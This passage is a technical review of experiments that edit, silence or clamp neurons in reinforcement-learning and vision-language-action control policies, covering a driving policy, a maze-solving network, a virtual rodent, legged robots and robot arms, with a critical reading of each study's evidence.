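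The difference between editing and direct takeover is less clear. Five people drove 20 maps each, so the gap between 95% and 92% is about three drives in 100. Cost was lower with editing for PPO but lower with direct takeover for SAC (0.42, against 0.80 with editing). The twelvefold difference in human input for PPO is partly due to how the researchers counted it. A key press can affect the car for many steps but counts only while the person holds the key, whereas a direct takeover counts throughout. Both methods require the person to watch the road the whole time.

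Li and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the method is "invariant to the network architectures and RL algorithms". One of these policies uses ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input and have no upper limit on their output. The other has six layers, with 128 neurons per layer instead of 256. People could steer both, but they succeeded less often than with the original PPO policy and gave nearly twice as much input. The researchers give no results for these two policies driving alone, so we can't tell how much the edits helped.

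A fairer comparison for editing would be a key that applies the brake directly for a preset time. It would need as few key presses as the edit, so the comparison would show whether acting on a neuron inside the network helps. Editing the neuron might help because the rest of the policy keeps steering. Li and colleagues report that a car braked through its neuron slows gradually and stays in its lane.

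### A blind robot among trees

A legged robot such as the A1 has no simple controls for a person to take over, and nobody could move its 12 joints by hand quickly enough to keep it upright. Li and colleagues trained an A1 policy to walk forward as fast as possible over bumpy ground, then placed the robot among randomly scattered trees. The policy receives 84 numbers, made up of the last three readings of the robot's orientation, yaw rate, joint angles and torques, and none of them shows where the trees are.

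They gave people keys that overwrote neurons matched to yaw rate and speed. The table compares the result with that of a policy trained among the trees with a depth camera. Distances are in the simulator's units, presumably metres, and are shown with the variation between repeats.

| Policy | Distance forward |
|---|---|
| Blind policy alone | 6.55 ± 0.04 |
| Blind policy with neuron editing | 16.94 ± 3.08 |
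| Policy with camera | 18.64 ± 6.45 |

The person again navigated, but the policy had to turn the robot without letting it fall. This is better evidence that the neurons are useful than the driving test, because a bad edit can make a walking robot fall but may only send a car into the next lane. The edited policy performed similarly to the policy with a camera, and the results vary too much to show which was better.

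The yaw-rate neuron is not surprising, since the policy receives yaw rate as an input. Forward speed is not a listed input, so a neuron that tracks it would have to combine other readings.

### Holding a heading

The remaining test removed the person. Li and colleagues took a policy for the four-legged ANYmal that had learned to follow a commanded yaw rate. To make the robot face a chosen direction, they normally use a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that works from the heading error $e$, the difference between the target and the current heading. It calculates

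$$u = K_P\,e + K_I \int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt},$$

so its output grows with the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed at which the error is changing. The constants $K$ set the weight of each part. In the ordinary arrangement, $u$ becomes the yaw-rate command in the policy's input. For the comparison, Li and colleagues fixed that command at zero and let a PID controller set the activation of the neuron matched to yaw rate.

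The robot followed its target heading about as precisely as with the ordinary command, but responded slightly more slowly when the target changed. Overwriting one neuron was enough to turn the robot, even while the rest of the network received a command to go straight.

This is clear evidence that a neuron can drive yaw, but the result is unsurprising for this policy. Training rewarded the network for turning on command, and the command had to reach the legs through the network's neurons. The test doesn't show that a policy without such a command would contain a similar neuron.

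Feedback also compensates for imprecision in the neuron's effect. Suppose the yaw rate is $k$ times the activation and the controller uses only the first term, so the activation is $K_P e$. The heading error $e$ then shrinks in proportion to $\exp(-kK_P t)$. If $kK_P$ is 2 per second, the error halves every 0.35 seconds. If the neuron is only half as effective, the error halves every 0.69 seconds, but the robot still ends up facing the right way. Accurate tracking requires the edit to have the right sign and enough strength, but not a precise match between the neuron and yaw rate.

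### What the experiments show about cause

Li and colleagues claim that the driving experiment demonstrates causality, and this is true for the particular neurons they overwrote. Setting one neuron to opposite values moved the car into opposite lanes, which a general disturbance to the network would be unlikely to do. The PPO, SAC, ReLU and six-layer policies all contained neurons that people could use, so the result isn't specific to one network.

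It is unclear whether frequency matching is a good way to find such neurons, because neither the paper nor its appendix compares the chosen neurons with random ones. For a car, random neurons might work quite well. A MetaDrive policy outputs only two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. Suppose that overwriting a random neuron shifts these two numbers in a random direction, and that the edit is a useful brake if this direction is within 10 degrees of the throttle axis, so that the steering changes little. The researcher can reverse the sign of the edit, so both ends of the axis count, and 40 of the 360 degrees are acceptable. By this rough estimate, 11% of neurons would work, or about 57 out of 512.

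There seems to be no independent replication of the driving result. In the student project on the UCLA RL Course website, the released policy drove on three maps with and without neuron editing. It reached its destination every time, with costs of 17, 8 and 1 without edits and zero on all three maps with them. This confirms that the released code works for other users, but the test was small and the students came from the university where two of the method's authors worked.

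The students also added a manoeuvre that brakes while changing lanes. To brake, they overwrote neuron 20 with −20, although the released brake setting uses neuron 249. They don't explain the change, which may be a typo. If neuron 20 does slow the car, at least two neurons in the same layer can slow it. The students write that the new manoeuvre makes collisions less likely, but report no measurements of it.

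Even without a random comparison, the experiments show that editing some single neurons can change a variable such as speed while the policy runs. The network could instead have spread the influence across so many neurons that no single one had a noticeable effect. The results do not show that the policy needs these neurons, or that it uses them to set speed or direction when unedited.

### Values that a neuron never reaches

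The brake setting of −20 is 20 times the largest magnitude a tanh neuron can produce. Li and colleagues describe $v$ as the neuron's *output*, so the edit comes after the tanh. The released lane-change values of −8.5 and 7 fit this description. If the edit came before the tanh, they would become −1 and 1 to within two millionths, and there would be no reason to tune them separately.

A value this large can outweigh the other inputs to neurons in the next layer. Suppose one of those neurons has a total input of 0.3 when the edited neuron is near zero, and the weight between the two is 0.1. The edited neuron can normally change this input by at most 0.1. Holding the edited neuron at −20 lowers the input by 2, to −1.7.

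| | Before the edit | During the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Total input | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| Output | 0.29 | −0.94 |
| Change in output per unit of input | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The output moves strongly in the other direction, which may slow the car. But the neuron also becomes about seven times less sensitive to its other inputs, including any that carry information about a nearby car. If many neurons saturate like this, the policy responds less to the road. The braking car stayed in its lane, so enough of the network must have kept working, but a bend or a second obstacle could be harder to handle.

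For a ReLU neuron, which never goes below zero, every negative edit is outside the normal range.

One remedy is to copy activations that the network produced in another situation. Researchers studying a maze-solving network tried both this and a hand-chosen value.

### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a policy that guides a mouse through a maze towards cheese. The policy sees the whole maze as a small colour image and chooses a direction at each step. Another group had trained it with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

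The policy is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a grid of 16 × 16 neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places, so the layer has 32,768 neurons. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels with high activations where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

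These channels work like maps, tracking the cheese by which of their neurons is active, whereas a speed neuron tracks speed by how high its activation is. To send the mouse to a part of the maze, Mini and colleagues picked the neuron in channel 55 for that part and overwrote its activation with 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese.

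To measure the effect, they calculated how likely the edited policy was to take the direct path to each square. If the path has $n$ steps and the policy takes the right action at step $i$ with probability $p_i$, the score is

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n},$$

which is a kind of average probability per step. They removed the cheese for this test, so the edit had no competition from it. On mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 alone and 0.695 for editing all eleven channels, with each overwritten neuron set to 1.

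Even with these scores, the mouse rarely walks a ten-step path without a wrong move, because small errors add up along the way. It does so only 1.3% of the time if the path's score is 0.647, and 2.6% of the time if the score is 0.695. These figures understate how often the mouse reaches the target, since it may still arrive after a detour. The edit worked best for squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner, and some other squares were nearly impossible to target.

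Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than editing all eleven channels did, so the network must also carry information about the cheese elsewhere. In an earlier blog post with the same title, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report that setting all of channel 55 to zero made the mouse only slightly less attracted to the cheese, as we would expect if several channels carry the same information. One neuron can redirect the mouse even though the policy hardly depends on the channel containing it.

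### Borrowed activations

The hand-chosen value of 5.5 raises the same doubt as the −20 in the driving policy. For a more natural edit, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of the eleven channels into its run on the original maze. Across 200 mazes, they checked whether this changed the policy's preferred action at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. The preferred action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

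The network itself had produced every copied value, though the combination with the other 117 channels was new. The difference between 40% and 11% therefore suggests that the channels influence the mouse mainly by encoding where the cheese is. The 11% shows that they also carry other information, perhaps about the walls.

For comparison, Turner and colleagues also copied activations into eleven other channels in the same layer and measured the average change in the policy's action probabilities over 30 mazes. Policy Dissection lacks this kind of comparison.

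| Channels edited | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese made a difference only for the channels that track it. The effect was modest, smaller than Turner had expected. Averaging over the whole maze may hide it, because most squares have only one sensible direction, so a change matters mainly at forks.

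A reader of the blog post asked whether channel 55 represents the mouse's motivation to find cheese or only its belief about where the cheese is. The distinction doesn't matter for steering, because a policy that seeks cheese will go wherever its network locates the cheese. The edit works in the expected direction because that location is a target, like the target speed of a cruise controller. Editing a neuron that represents the mouse's own position might send the mouse the other way.

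Reversing an edit did not always reverse its effect. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the layer's activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference in 100 mazes made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtraction probably removes information about the cheese that the later layers use, while addition only repeats information that is already present. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when added. Policy Dissection's sign rule assumes that $v$ and $-v$ have opposite effects, which held for the car's lane changes but doesn't hold for every edit.

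### Keys, locks and a different code

A later project applied the same approach to a game with several goals and found that the channels were organised differently. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a policy that collects a blue, a green and a red key in turn to reach a gem. The same channels respond to all three keys, rather than separate channels for each, and their activation levels differ by target.

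In a test maze with no locks, the policy went for the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one late layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 instead made it choose the red key in 52% of trials. In an earlier layer, adding 0.3 made it choose the red key in 75%. The sign and size of the edit needed depended on the layer, and the project found no reliable way to predict them.

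The project also overwrote single neurons in the late layer to attract the policy to a location. Most successful edits needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the neuron's normal activations. The author regards these edits as evidence about the structure of the weights, not about how the policy normally chooses a target.

An edit within the normal range gave a cleaner result. In this network, strongly negative activations mark parts of the maze the policy still has to visit, and they rise towards zero once it has collected the key there. Holding the activations at zero in three of the maze's four arms sent the policy to the fourth arm every time. It avoided the other three whichever key they contained, and editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep it out of them. Most of these results come from one saved copy of one network, and the roles of individual channels drifted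 as training continued.

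## Silencing and clamping neurons to test whether they are needed

Overwriting a neuron can make a car brake or send a mouse to the wrong part of a maze, but it doesn't show whether the policy normally relies on that neuron. To test this, researchers silence the neuron and look for failures.

If silencing a neuron does not impair the policy, the neuron may do nothing, or it may be redundant because other neurons carry the same information. If silencing does impair the policy, the result can mislead when the value at which the researcher holds the neuron is itself a strong signal.

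### How a second neuron hides the first

Suppose the invented cruise controller has two neurons that both copy the car's speed $v$ and share the work equally:

$$u = 1 - 0.5\,h_1 - 0.5\,h_2.$$

With both neurons working, an error in speed shrinks by 10% per step. If we hold $h_1$ at its average of 1, the error shrinks by only 5% per step. After a gust, the car then needs about 14 steps to halve the error instead of 7. It still gets back to the right speed, so we would miss the change if we checked only the final speed. If we hold both neurons at 1, the error never shrinks.

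Holding $h_1$ at zero instead changes the push to $1 - 0.5v$, and the car settles at a speed of 2. A neuron that copies speed is normally at zero only when the car is standing still, so silencing it this way makes the car speed up.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the same point about language models. They paired true statements with false ones and treated every edit to a neuron as a dose on one scale, where +1 is the neuron's own value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron is at 4 for a true statement and at 0 for its false partner, setting it to zero inserts the signal for "false" instead of removing the neuron's signal. Only the midpoint value, 2, would be neutral.

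They also examined why other parts of a model seem to compensate when a neuron is silenced. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 52 already opposed the neuron in proportion to its signal, so silencing it only removed that opposition. Similarly, $h_2$ in the cruise controller keeps the same weight whether or not $h_1$ works. In a control policy, the closed loop adds another source of compensation.

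One remedy is to silence neurons in many combinations. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly, averages what neuron $i$ adds to the score as neurons join the network one by one:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\big[\,V(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi)\,\big].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of possible orders, $S_\pi$ contains the neurons that come before $i$ in order $\pi$, and $V$ is the score when only the listed neurons work. If either of two neurons is enough to earn 100 points, silencing them one at a time gives each an importance of zero, but their Shapley values are 50 each.

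Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared the two approaches on a tiny network that played the arcade game *Space Invaders*. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0, whose output meant "do nothing", barely changed the score. Yet cutting just this neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. The connection normally kept the neuron quiet, and without it one of the inputs drove the neuron's activity so high that the agent froze. Cutting that input as well restored the agent's play. Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders ranked neuron 0 first.

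Sampling so many combinations takes a lot of computation in a large network. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a shorter method for language models, which removes the main group of components first and then looks for weak ones that have become important. Researchers can also use knowledge of the circuit to choose the groups. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) describes a simulated rat whose controller includes cell types known from real rodents. Silencing two of these types, V0v and V0d, made the rat bound instead of trot, as it does in mice. Most trained policies have no labelled cell types, so researchers have to choose the groups by measurement.

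### Half a layer of a virtual rodent

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) chose neurons by how much their activity changed during a movement. Their simulated rat has 38 controllable degrees of freedom and a camera on its head. A single network learned four tasks, including jumping over gaps and foraging in a maze. The network has a recurrent core layer, trained to predict future reward, followed by one to three recurrent policy layers, trained to choose actions. Each layer has 128 neurons.

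The silencing tests used a task in which the rodent taps a ball with a forepaw and taps it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100. Two trained networks reliably used rearing up and a spinning jump to do this. Merel and colleagues ranked the neurons by how far their activity departed from normal during these movements, then held groups of neurons at their average values between the first and second taps.

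Merel and colleagues silenced 64 neurons in the final policy layer, and the rodent could no longer perform the spinning jump properly. When they silenced core neurons instead, it still jumped but sometimes missed the ball. Silencing policy neurons also reduced the success rate more than silencing core neurons did, for several sizes of silenced group. They concluded that the policy layers produce the movement, while the core represents the task and helps to direct the movement at objects.

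The wiring makes this division of labour plausible. The policy layers receive information about the body and the camera image directly, as well as through the core, so they can keep the rodent moving when the core is disturbed. But 64 neurons is half the layer, and Merel and colleagues report no comparison with 64 neurons chosen at random. The jump may depend on those particular neurons, or it may fail whenever any half of the layer stops responding.

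They also tried to evoke movements. They recorded the average time course of each neuron's activity during natural spins, then replayed it in a layer while the rodent was doing the tapping task. This sometimes made the rodent spin, depending on its posture and what it was doing at the time, and worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. Replaying activity in the core rarely produced a spin, but it did produce sudden dashes like those the rodent makes when searching a maze.

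We would expect a fixed recording to depend on posture. During a natural spin, the activity responds to the body's position at each moment, but a replay repeats an average sequence whether or not the paws are in the right place. The replay therefore shows that activity in the policy layers can drive a spin from some postures. The silencing experiment shows that the jump depends on a large part of the final layer.

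### Pushing a robot while its neurons are silent

A policy may need some neurons only in an emergency. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024), who found a speed axis in the ANYmal policy, tested this in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* by silencing neurons and pushing the robot sideways in the same trial. The push had a force of 3.5 times the robot's weight and lasted 80 milliseconds, which is enough to give the robot a sideways speed of about 2.7 metres per second, ignoring friction with the ground.

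They always pushed at the same point in the stride, just as the left front and right hind feet landed. Their best policy, which had trained on rough terrain with much weaker pushes, recovered from these pushes almost every time, but recovery could fall to 5% if the push came 200 milliseconds later. Fixing the timing gave them a baseline near 100%, so any harm was easy to see.

They began with the network's inputs. The table shows what happened when they removed one signal at a time.

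| Input silenced | Ordinary walking | Recovery after a push |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 100% |
| Sideways speed | More sideways slip | 0% |
| Roll rate | No visible change | 12% |
| Roll angle | No visible change | 55% |
| Pitch rate | No visible change | 99% |
| Forward speed | Faster | 78% |

Testing only ordinary walking would suggest that the robot doesn't need its roll rate. The forward-speed result matches the invented cruise controller. With the signal fixed at zero, the policy keeps responding as if the robot were too slow, and the robot speeds up until it falls. Rush and colleagues attribute this to positive feedback, though losing the normal negative feedback would be enough to explain it.

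The recurrent neurons have no such labels. Each of the 128 recurrent units has a cell state, which stores longer-term memory, and a hidden state, which is the unit's output. Rush and colleagues treat each of these states as a neuron and silence it by holding it at its average value over a normal stride. With all of them silenced, the robot still walked but slowed to 1.6 metres per second.

To find the cell neurons that mattered for recovery, they ran 400 trials in parallel and silenced a different random set of eight in each. They repeated this, adding eight more neurons to every set each round, until all 128 were silent. This took 16 rounds, or 6,400 pushes. In the first round, each neuron was silent in about 25 trials. For every neuron, they compared how often the robot recovered with it active and with it silenced. Averaging over many random groups is similar in spirit to the Shapley value,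 and it can reveal that a neuron matters even if it has a backup, because some groups will silence the backup too.

Seven cell neurons stood out, and silencing only those cut recovery from 100% to 3%. Silencing random neurons reduced recovery nearly as much only when almost all 128 were silenced. This comparison makes the result much stronger evidence of a specific role than the rodent experiment. Testing every possible set of seven would have been impractical, because there are about 95 billion.

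### The hip reflex

Rush and colleagues also worked backwards from the movement that kept the robot from falling. After the push, its right hind leg swung rapidly out to the right and landed wide of the body, with the hip reaching 150 degrees. Under a less robust policy, trained on rough terrain without pushes, the hip reached only about 100 degrees and the robot fell.

To estimate how much each neuron contributed to this hip movement, they multiplied its activation $h_i$ by the effect of a small change in it on the hip torque $\tau$:

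$$\text{contribution}_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial \tau}{\partial h_i}.$$

The same calculation for the inputs suggested that sideways speed drove the first part of the reflex and that roll angle contributed later. Four of the hidden neurons that feed the output departed most from their usual contributions, and silencing them reduced recovery to 42%.

The calculation was less useful for the cell neurons, because it had picked out only two of the seven that the random trials identified. According to Rush and colleagues, the other five do not drive this hip movement but still matter for balance. A search for neurons that drive one visible movement can therefore miss neurons that the robot needs to stay up.

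The silencing began at the start of each trial, before the push, so it may also have altered the robot's gait. The robot could then have fallen because its posture was worse when the push came, rather than because it had lost a reflex. Silencing the seven neurons at the moment of the push would separate these explanations. Pushing the robot in other directions and at other moments would also show whether the neurons serve balance in general or only this one recovery.

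### An agent that measures distance by speed

Hawes and Nolan provide the most detailed comparison of what neurons track with what behaviour depends on. Their recurrent agents must add up their speeds to find a reward zone when no cue marks it. The track is 200 units long, and the zone runs from 95 to 105. At each step the agent either stops or moves forward at a randomly drawn speed. The agent they examined most closely has 512 recurrent neurons, followed by four feed-forward layers.

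Its recurrent activity is

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t),$$

where $x_t$ contains the inputs. Each neuron therefore affects both the current action and the network's memory.

Hawes and Nolan described the activity by its principal components and clamped them one at a time. If $q_k$ is the direction of component $k$, with length 1, and $\bar h$ is the average activity, the edit is

$$p_{k,t} = q_k \cdot (h_t - \bar h), \qquad h_t' = h_t + (c - p_{k,t})\,q_k.$$

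This replaces the component's value $p_{k,t}$ with a constant $c$ and leaves the other components unchanged at that step. Setting $c$ to zero holds the component at its average, which is like silencing a neuron but for a whole direction. The edited activity goes to the output layers and back into the recurrent layer.

Four components were enough to keep track of position, although the agent then earned fewer rewards. It needed 15 components to earn more than 99% of the rewards, and over 35 when Hawes and Nolan changed the distribution of speeds. Component 3 carried most of the information about speed. Clamping it had little effect at the speeds used in training but mattered at unfamiliar speeds. A researcher who tested only the training speeds might have concluded that the agent tracks speed but doesn't need to.

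Clamping component 6, a minor pattern, cut performance on trials without a cue by 93%, but a decoder could still read the agent's position from the network almost as well as before. The position information seems to have survived, so the clamp probably disrupted how the agent used it to decide when to stop.

Hawes and Nolan confirmed that, during this clamp, the main pattern of activity stayed on its usual path and individual neurons stayed within their usual ranges. This makes general damage a much less likely explanation for the effect of component 6, though the checks could still miss an unusual combination of activity outside the main pattern.

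A component's share of the variance measures how much it varies, but later layers can amplify a small variation. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, found a similar mismatch between activity and influence in a recurrent network that predicted a chaotic signal. One neuron barely fluctuated but contributed considerably to the output.

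Small signals may also correct errors. When Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single step, the network's estimate of position went wrong and then recovered on the next step. Without the many weak patterns in the recurrent weights, the error remained. At half the usual speed, removing the weak patterns' input to the two main patterns eliminated rewards on trials without a cue. This shows why a small signal can still be necessary, although Hawes and Nolan do not identify component 6 as one of these corrections.

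### Neurons chosen by effect or by correlation

To measure the effect of single neurons, Hawes and Nolan ran the network through a whole trial at a constant speed of 1, with prepared inputs that broke the closed loop. They zeroed one neuron's output to the rest of the recurrent layer, left its connection to the output layers intact, and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. They call this distance the neuron's displacement score.

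The small groups of neurons that predictably shifted where the agent stopped were made up of neurons with high displacement scores. Hawes and Nolan could produce this shift by multiplying the activations of just eight such neurons by factors such as 0.3 or 2.25 while the agent ran freely.

Groups chosen by their loading on a leading component (a neuron's weight in that pattern of activity) had to be larger than groups chosen by displacement score. This comparison favours the displacement score, because the score already measures an effect on stopping. It is still informative, since Hawes and Nolan calculated the score for single neurons at one fixed speed, and the small groups it selected also worked with variable speeds and with activations scaled up instead of silenced.

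The extended data contain a more direct test of whether the neurons that track location are the ones the agent needs. Hawes and Nolan took the 16 neurons whose activity correlated best with the agent's location and silenced the eight with the higher displacement scores, then the eight with the lower scores. They did the same, in groups of five, with the ten neurons that had the largest loadings on component 2. Silencing neurons with similar activity or similar loadings could have markedly different effects on behaviour. So even among the neurons that track location best, the correlation is a poor guide to which ones the agent uses to find the reward.

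Random groups of neurons served as a baseline for these tests. Hawes and Nolan repeated the silencing in networks with different sizes, activation functions and starting weights.

### What the three designs have in common

| | Virtual rodent | Legged robot | Reward-finding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers chose the neurons | Change in activity during a movement | Falls in random silencing trials | Shift in stopping place |
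| Number edited | 64 of 128 | 7 of 128 | 8 of 512 |
| Edit | Hold at average | Hold at average over a stride | Set to zero or scale |
| Result | Spinning jump disrupted | Recovery falls from 100% to 3% | Stopping place moves |

The two studies that chose neurons by their measured effect found small groups with a large influence. The rodent study chose neurons by their activity and silenced half a layer, but the tasks differ too much for the group sizes to prove that one way of choosing neurons is better. The comparison within the reward-finding agent is more convincing because the network and task stay the same.

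In all three cases, whether neurons are needed also depends on the behaviour being measured and the conditions of the test. The rodent still jumps without some of its core neurons, but it aims less accurately. The robot can walk without its recurrent neurons, but it falls after a shove if seven particular ones are silenced. The reward-finding agent can do its task without its main speed component as long as the speeds don't change.

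### From recurrent networks to feed-forward policies

The policies in Li and colleagues' experiments are feed-forward, so they have no memory from one step to the next, and an edit can have a lasting effect only by changing the state of the body or its surroundings. All three silencing studies used recurrent networks, where the effect of an edit can also persist in the network's own activity. When Rush and colleagues briefly shifted the ANYmal policy's activity along its normal direction of movement, the robot's stride stayed out of phase afterwards, while a shift at right angles to that direction soon faded.

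A feed-forward policy cannot add up speeds over time, so it has no counterpart to the reward-finding agent's memory for position. It could have a counterpart to the hip reflex, because the current observation includes both sideways speed and roll angle. An earlier study of the same robot, *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023), found that a feed-forward policy withstood pushes better than two recurrent ones when none of them had been trained with pushes. After training with pushes, the better recurrent policy overtook it. Memory evidently helps with hard pushes, but a robot can recover from many pushes without it.

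Meyes and colleagues set blocks of neighbouring neurons to zero in feed-forward policies with 400 neurons in the first layer and 300 in the second. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so these blocks are much like random groups. An agent that balanced a pole on a cart performed just as well without 30% of its first-layer neurons and usually coped with losing half, but losing 30% of the second layer nearly always impaired it severely. On a task with a fixed pendulum, the second layer was more robust than the first.

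In a feed-forward agent that had to swing a pole up from a moving cart, silencing either of two blocks of 20 first-layer neurons made it fail, while silencing almost any other block of that size did little harm. Silencing some larger blocks even raised the reward. Particular small groups can therefore matter in feed-forward policies too, and the effect of silencing again depends on the task.

Meyes and colleagues offer two explanations for why silencing some blocks does no harm. The network may have more neurons than it needs, or other neurons may duplicate the silenced ones. Silencing pairs of blocks would help to distinguish these explanations. If silencing either block alone does no harm but silencing both makes the pole fall, each block compensates for the loss of the other. If silencing a block does no harm whichever other blocks are also silenced, the network probably doesn't need it.

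Neuron 249, the braking neuron in Li and colleagues' driving policy, would be a good candidate for this test. A researcher could hold it at its average activation while the car approaches a queue of traffic, then do the same with random neurons from the same layer and compare the results. If the car still brakes normally with neuron 249 held, the next step would be to silence neuron 20 as well, since the students who reproduced the released settings used that neuron as a brake.

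## Fixed edits in vision-language-action models

A researcher can edit each of the 512 neurons in an Ant policy and watch what the robot does. OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm from images and instructions, has about 352,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers alone, so testing each one ten times would take about 3.5 million runs. To change the arm's speed or height, researchers need a quicker way to choose what to edit. Some choose neurons by the words they promote, and others choose directions with linear probes or sparse autoencoders.

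Most of these edits are fixed, meaning the researcher picks a value or direction in advance and applies it regardless of what the arm is doing.

### Neurons that promote words

Engineers make a vision-language-action model by taking a model that answers questions about images in text and training it on robot demonstrations. In OpenVLA and a similar model, π0-FAST, the final step that produced text now produces actions. Some rarely used vocabulary entries become codes for movements, and the trained model outputs only those codes. But a researcher can still calculate the score the model would give to any ordinary word.

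Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used these scores to find neurons for "fast", "slow", "up" and "low" without recording any movement. Each layer of the model adds its result to a running list of numbers. Feed-forward neuron $i$ contributes a fixed vector $w_i$, multiplied by the neuron's activation $f_i(x)$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

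At the end, the model scores each vocabulary entry $k$ by multiplying the finished list by a vector $u_k$. Häon and colleagues apply this last step to the neuron's own vector:

$$\mathrm{score}_i(k) = u_k \cdot w_i$$

The entries with the highest scores become the neuron's label. If a neuron scores 0.3 for "fast" and its activation is 2, it adds 0.6 to the model's score for "fast", as long as later layers don't change its contribution. For one OpenVLA neuron, the top five entries are all spellings of "up". For another, the top entry is "up" and the second is the code for a movement. To steer the robot, Häon and colleagues set the activations of a group of such neurons to the same positive number.

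Policy Dissection starts from how a neuron's activation varies as the robot moves, whereas this method starts from the neuron's outgoing weights. The label therefore does not depend on the stride, the delay between neuron and body, or the units of speed. It also gives a sign, because a positive activation promotes the word and a negative one suppresses it. But the label is not evidence that the neuron tracks speed, or even that it is active when the arm moves. Steering could work without either if the model has learned to connect the word "fast" with fast movements, and only an edit can test that.

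Many neuron labels still apply after robot training. Häon and colleagues sampled ten neurons from every layer of the model π0 and of the text model it came from, and found recognisable patterns at similar rates in both. But this is weak evidence that π0 uses those patterns to control a robot. For example, one neuron in its last layer promotes Spanish first names such as Javier and Jorge, which is unlikely to help move a robot arm.

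### "Fast" and "up" in simulation

Häon and colleagues tested their labels on LIBERO-Long, ten simulated tasks in which an arm must complete several steps, such as moving objects into containers. They hand-picked groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons and groups of "slow" neurons of the same sizes, and overwrote them with values from 2 to 20. They ran each setting ten times per task.

On average, the gripper moved 27.73% further with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones. Effect sizes (the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread) ranged from −0.091, where the "fast" neurons produced slightly less movement than the "slow" ones, to 1.419, which is a large difference.

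Häon and colleagues report that all ten of their comparisons were significant at $p < 0.001$, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of $d = -0.091$. If $d$ is the mean difference between paired runs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, the test statistic is $t = d\sqrt{n}$. With 100 pairs, $t$ is −0.91, but significance at that level requires a magnitude of about 3.4, which would take about 1,300 pairs. They may have counted time steps as separate samples, or calculated $d$ using the standard deviation across runs rather than that of the paired differences.

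The comparison also doesn't show which group caused a gap between "fast" and "slow". The "fast" group could have sped the arm up, or the "slow" group could have slowed it down or interfered more with the task. Comparing each group with the unedited model would distinguish these explanations. Distance covered doesn't measure success, since an arm that wanders past its target also covers more distance.

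To find neurons for "up", Häon and colleagues used an algorithm that grouped neurons with similar labels and picked the group closest to the word. Editing neurons from the first half of the layers gave an average displacement of 0.007, compared with 0.086 for the second half and 0.098 for all layers. We would expect later layers to have more effect, because the labels are based on the assumption that a neuron's vector reaches the output unchanged. This is nearly true in the last layer, but a vector from the first layer passes through 31 more layers.

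Häon and colleagues report the displacement along the y axis, but the vertical axis in this simulator is normally z, as it is in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Unless they relabelled the axes, the "up" neurons moved the arm sideways.

### "Slow" and "low" on a real arm

The second set of tests used π0-FAST and a UR5, an industrial robot arm. Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on their own demonstrations. In 75 of them, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height. In another 120, it carried a toy seal to a plate at a slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions paired with the demonstrations never mentioned height or speed.

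Each edit set the activations of six neurons, chosen by keyword, to 10. The table compares the edited model with the unedited one over ten runs.

| Group | What its neurons promote | Measurement | Result | Did the arm carry out the edited actions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "low", and in two cases also "high" | Greatest height | Lower | Yes |
| High | "high" | Greatest height | About the same | Yes |
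| Slow | "slow" (three neurons), "safe" (three) | Size of each predicted step | Smaller | No |
| Fast | "fast" (four neurons), "risk" (two) | Size of each predicted step | About the same | No |

Adding the words to the instruction had a weaker effect than editing the neurons. Overwriting six random neurons made little difference.

In the speed test, Häon and colleagues calculated what the model would do under every edit at each step. The arm carried out only the unedited action, so the edits never changed the robot's speed. This made the comparison clean, because every version of the model received the same images and joint positions, but it also meant that the edits weren't tested in a closed loop. Edits to the "slow" neurons made the model predict smaller steps from positions that an unedited arm had reached. If the arm had taken those smaller steps, the model would have received different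 images, and it might then have sped up to compensate, slowed down further or stalled.

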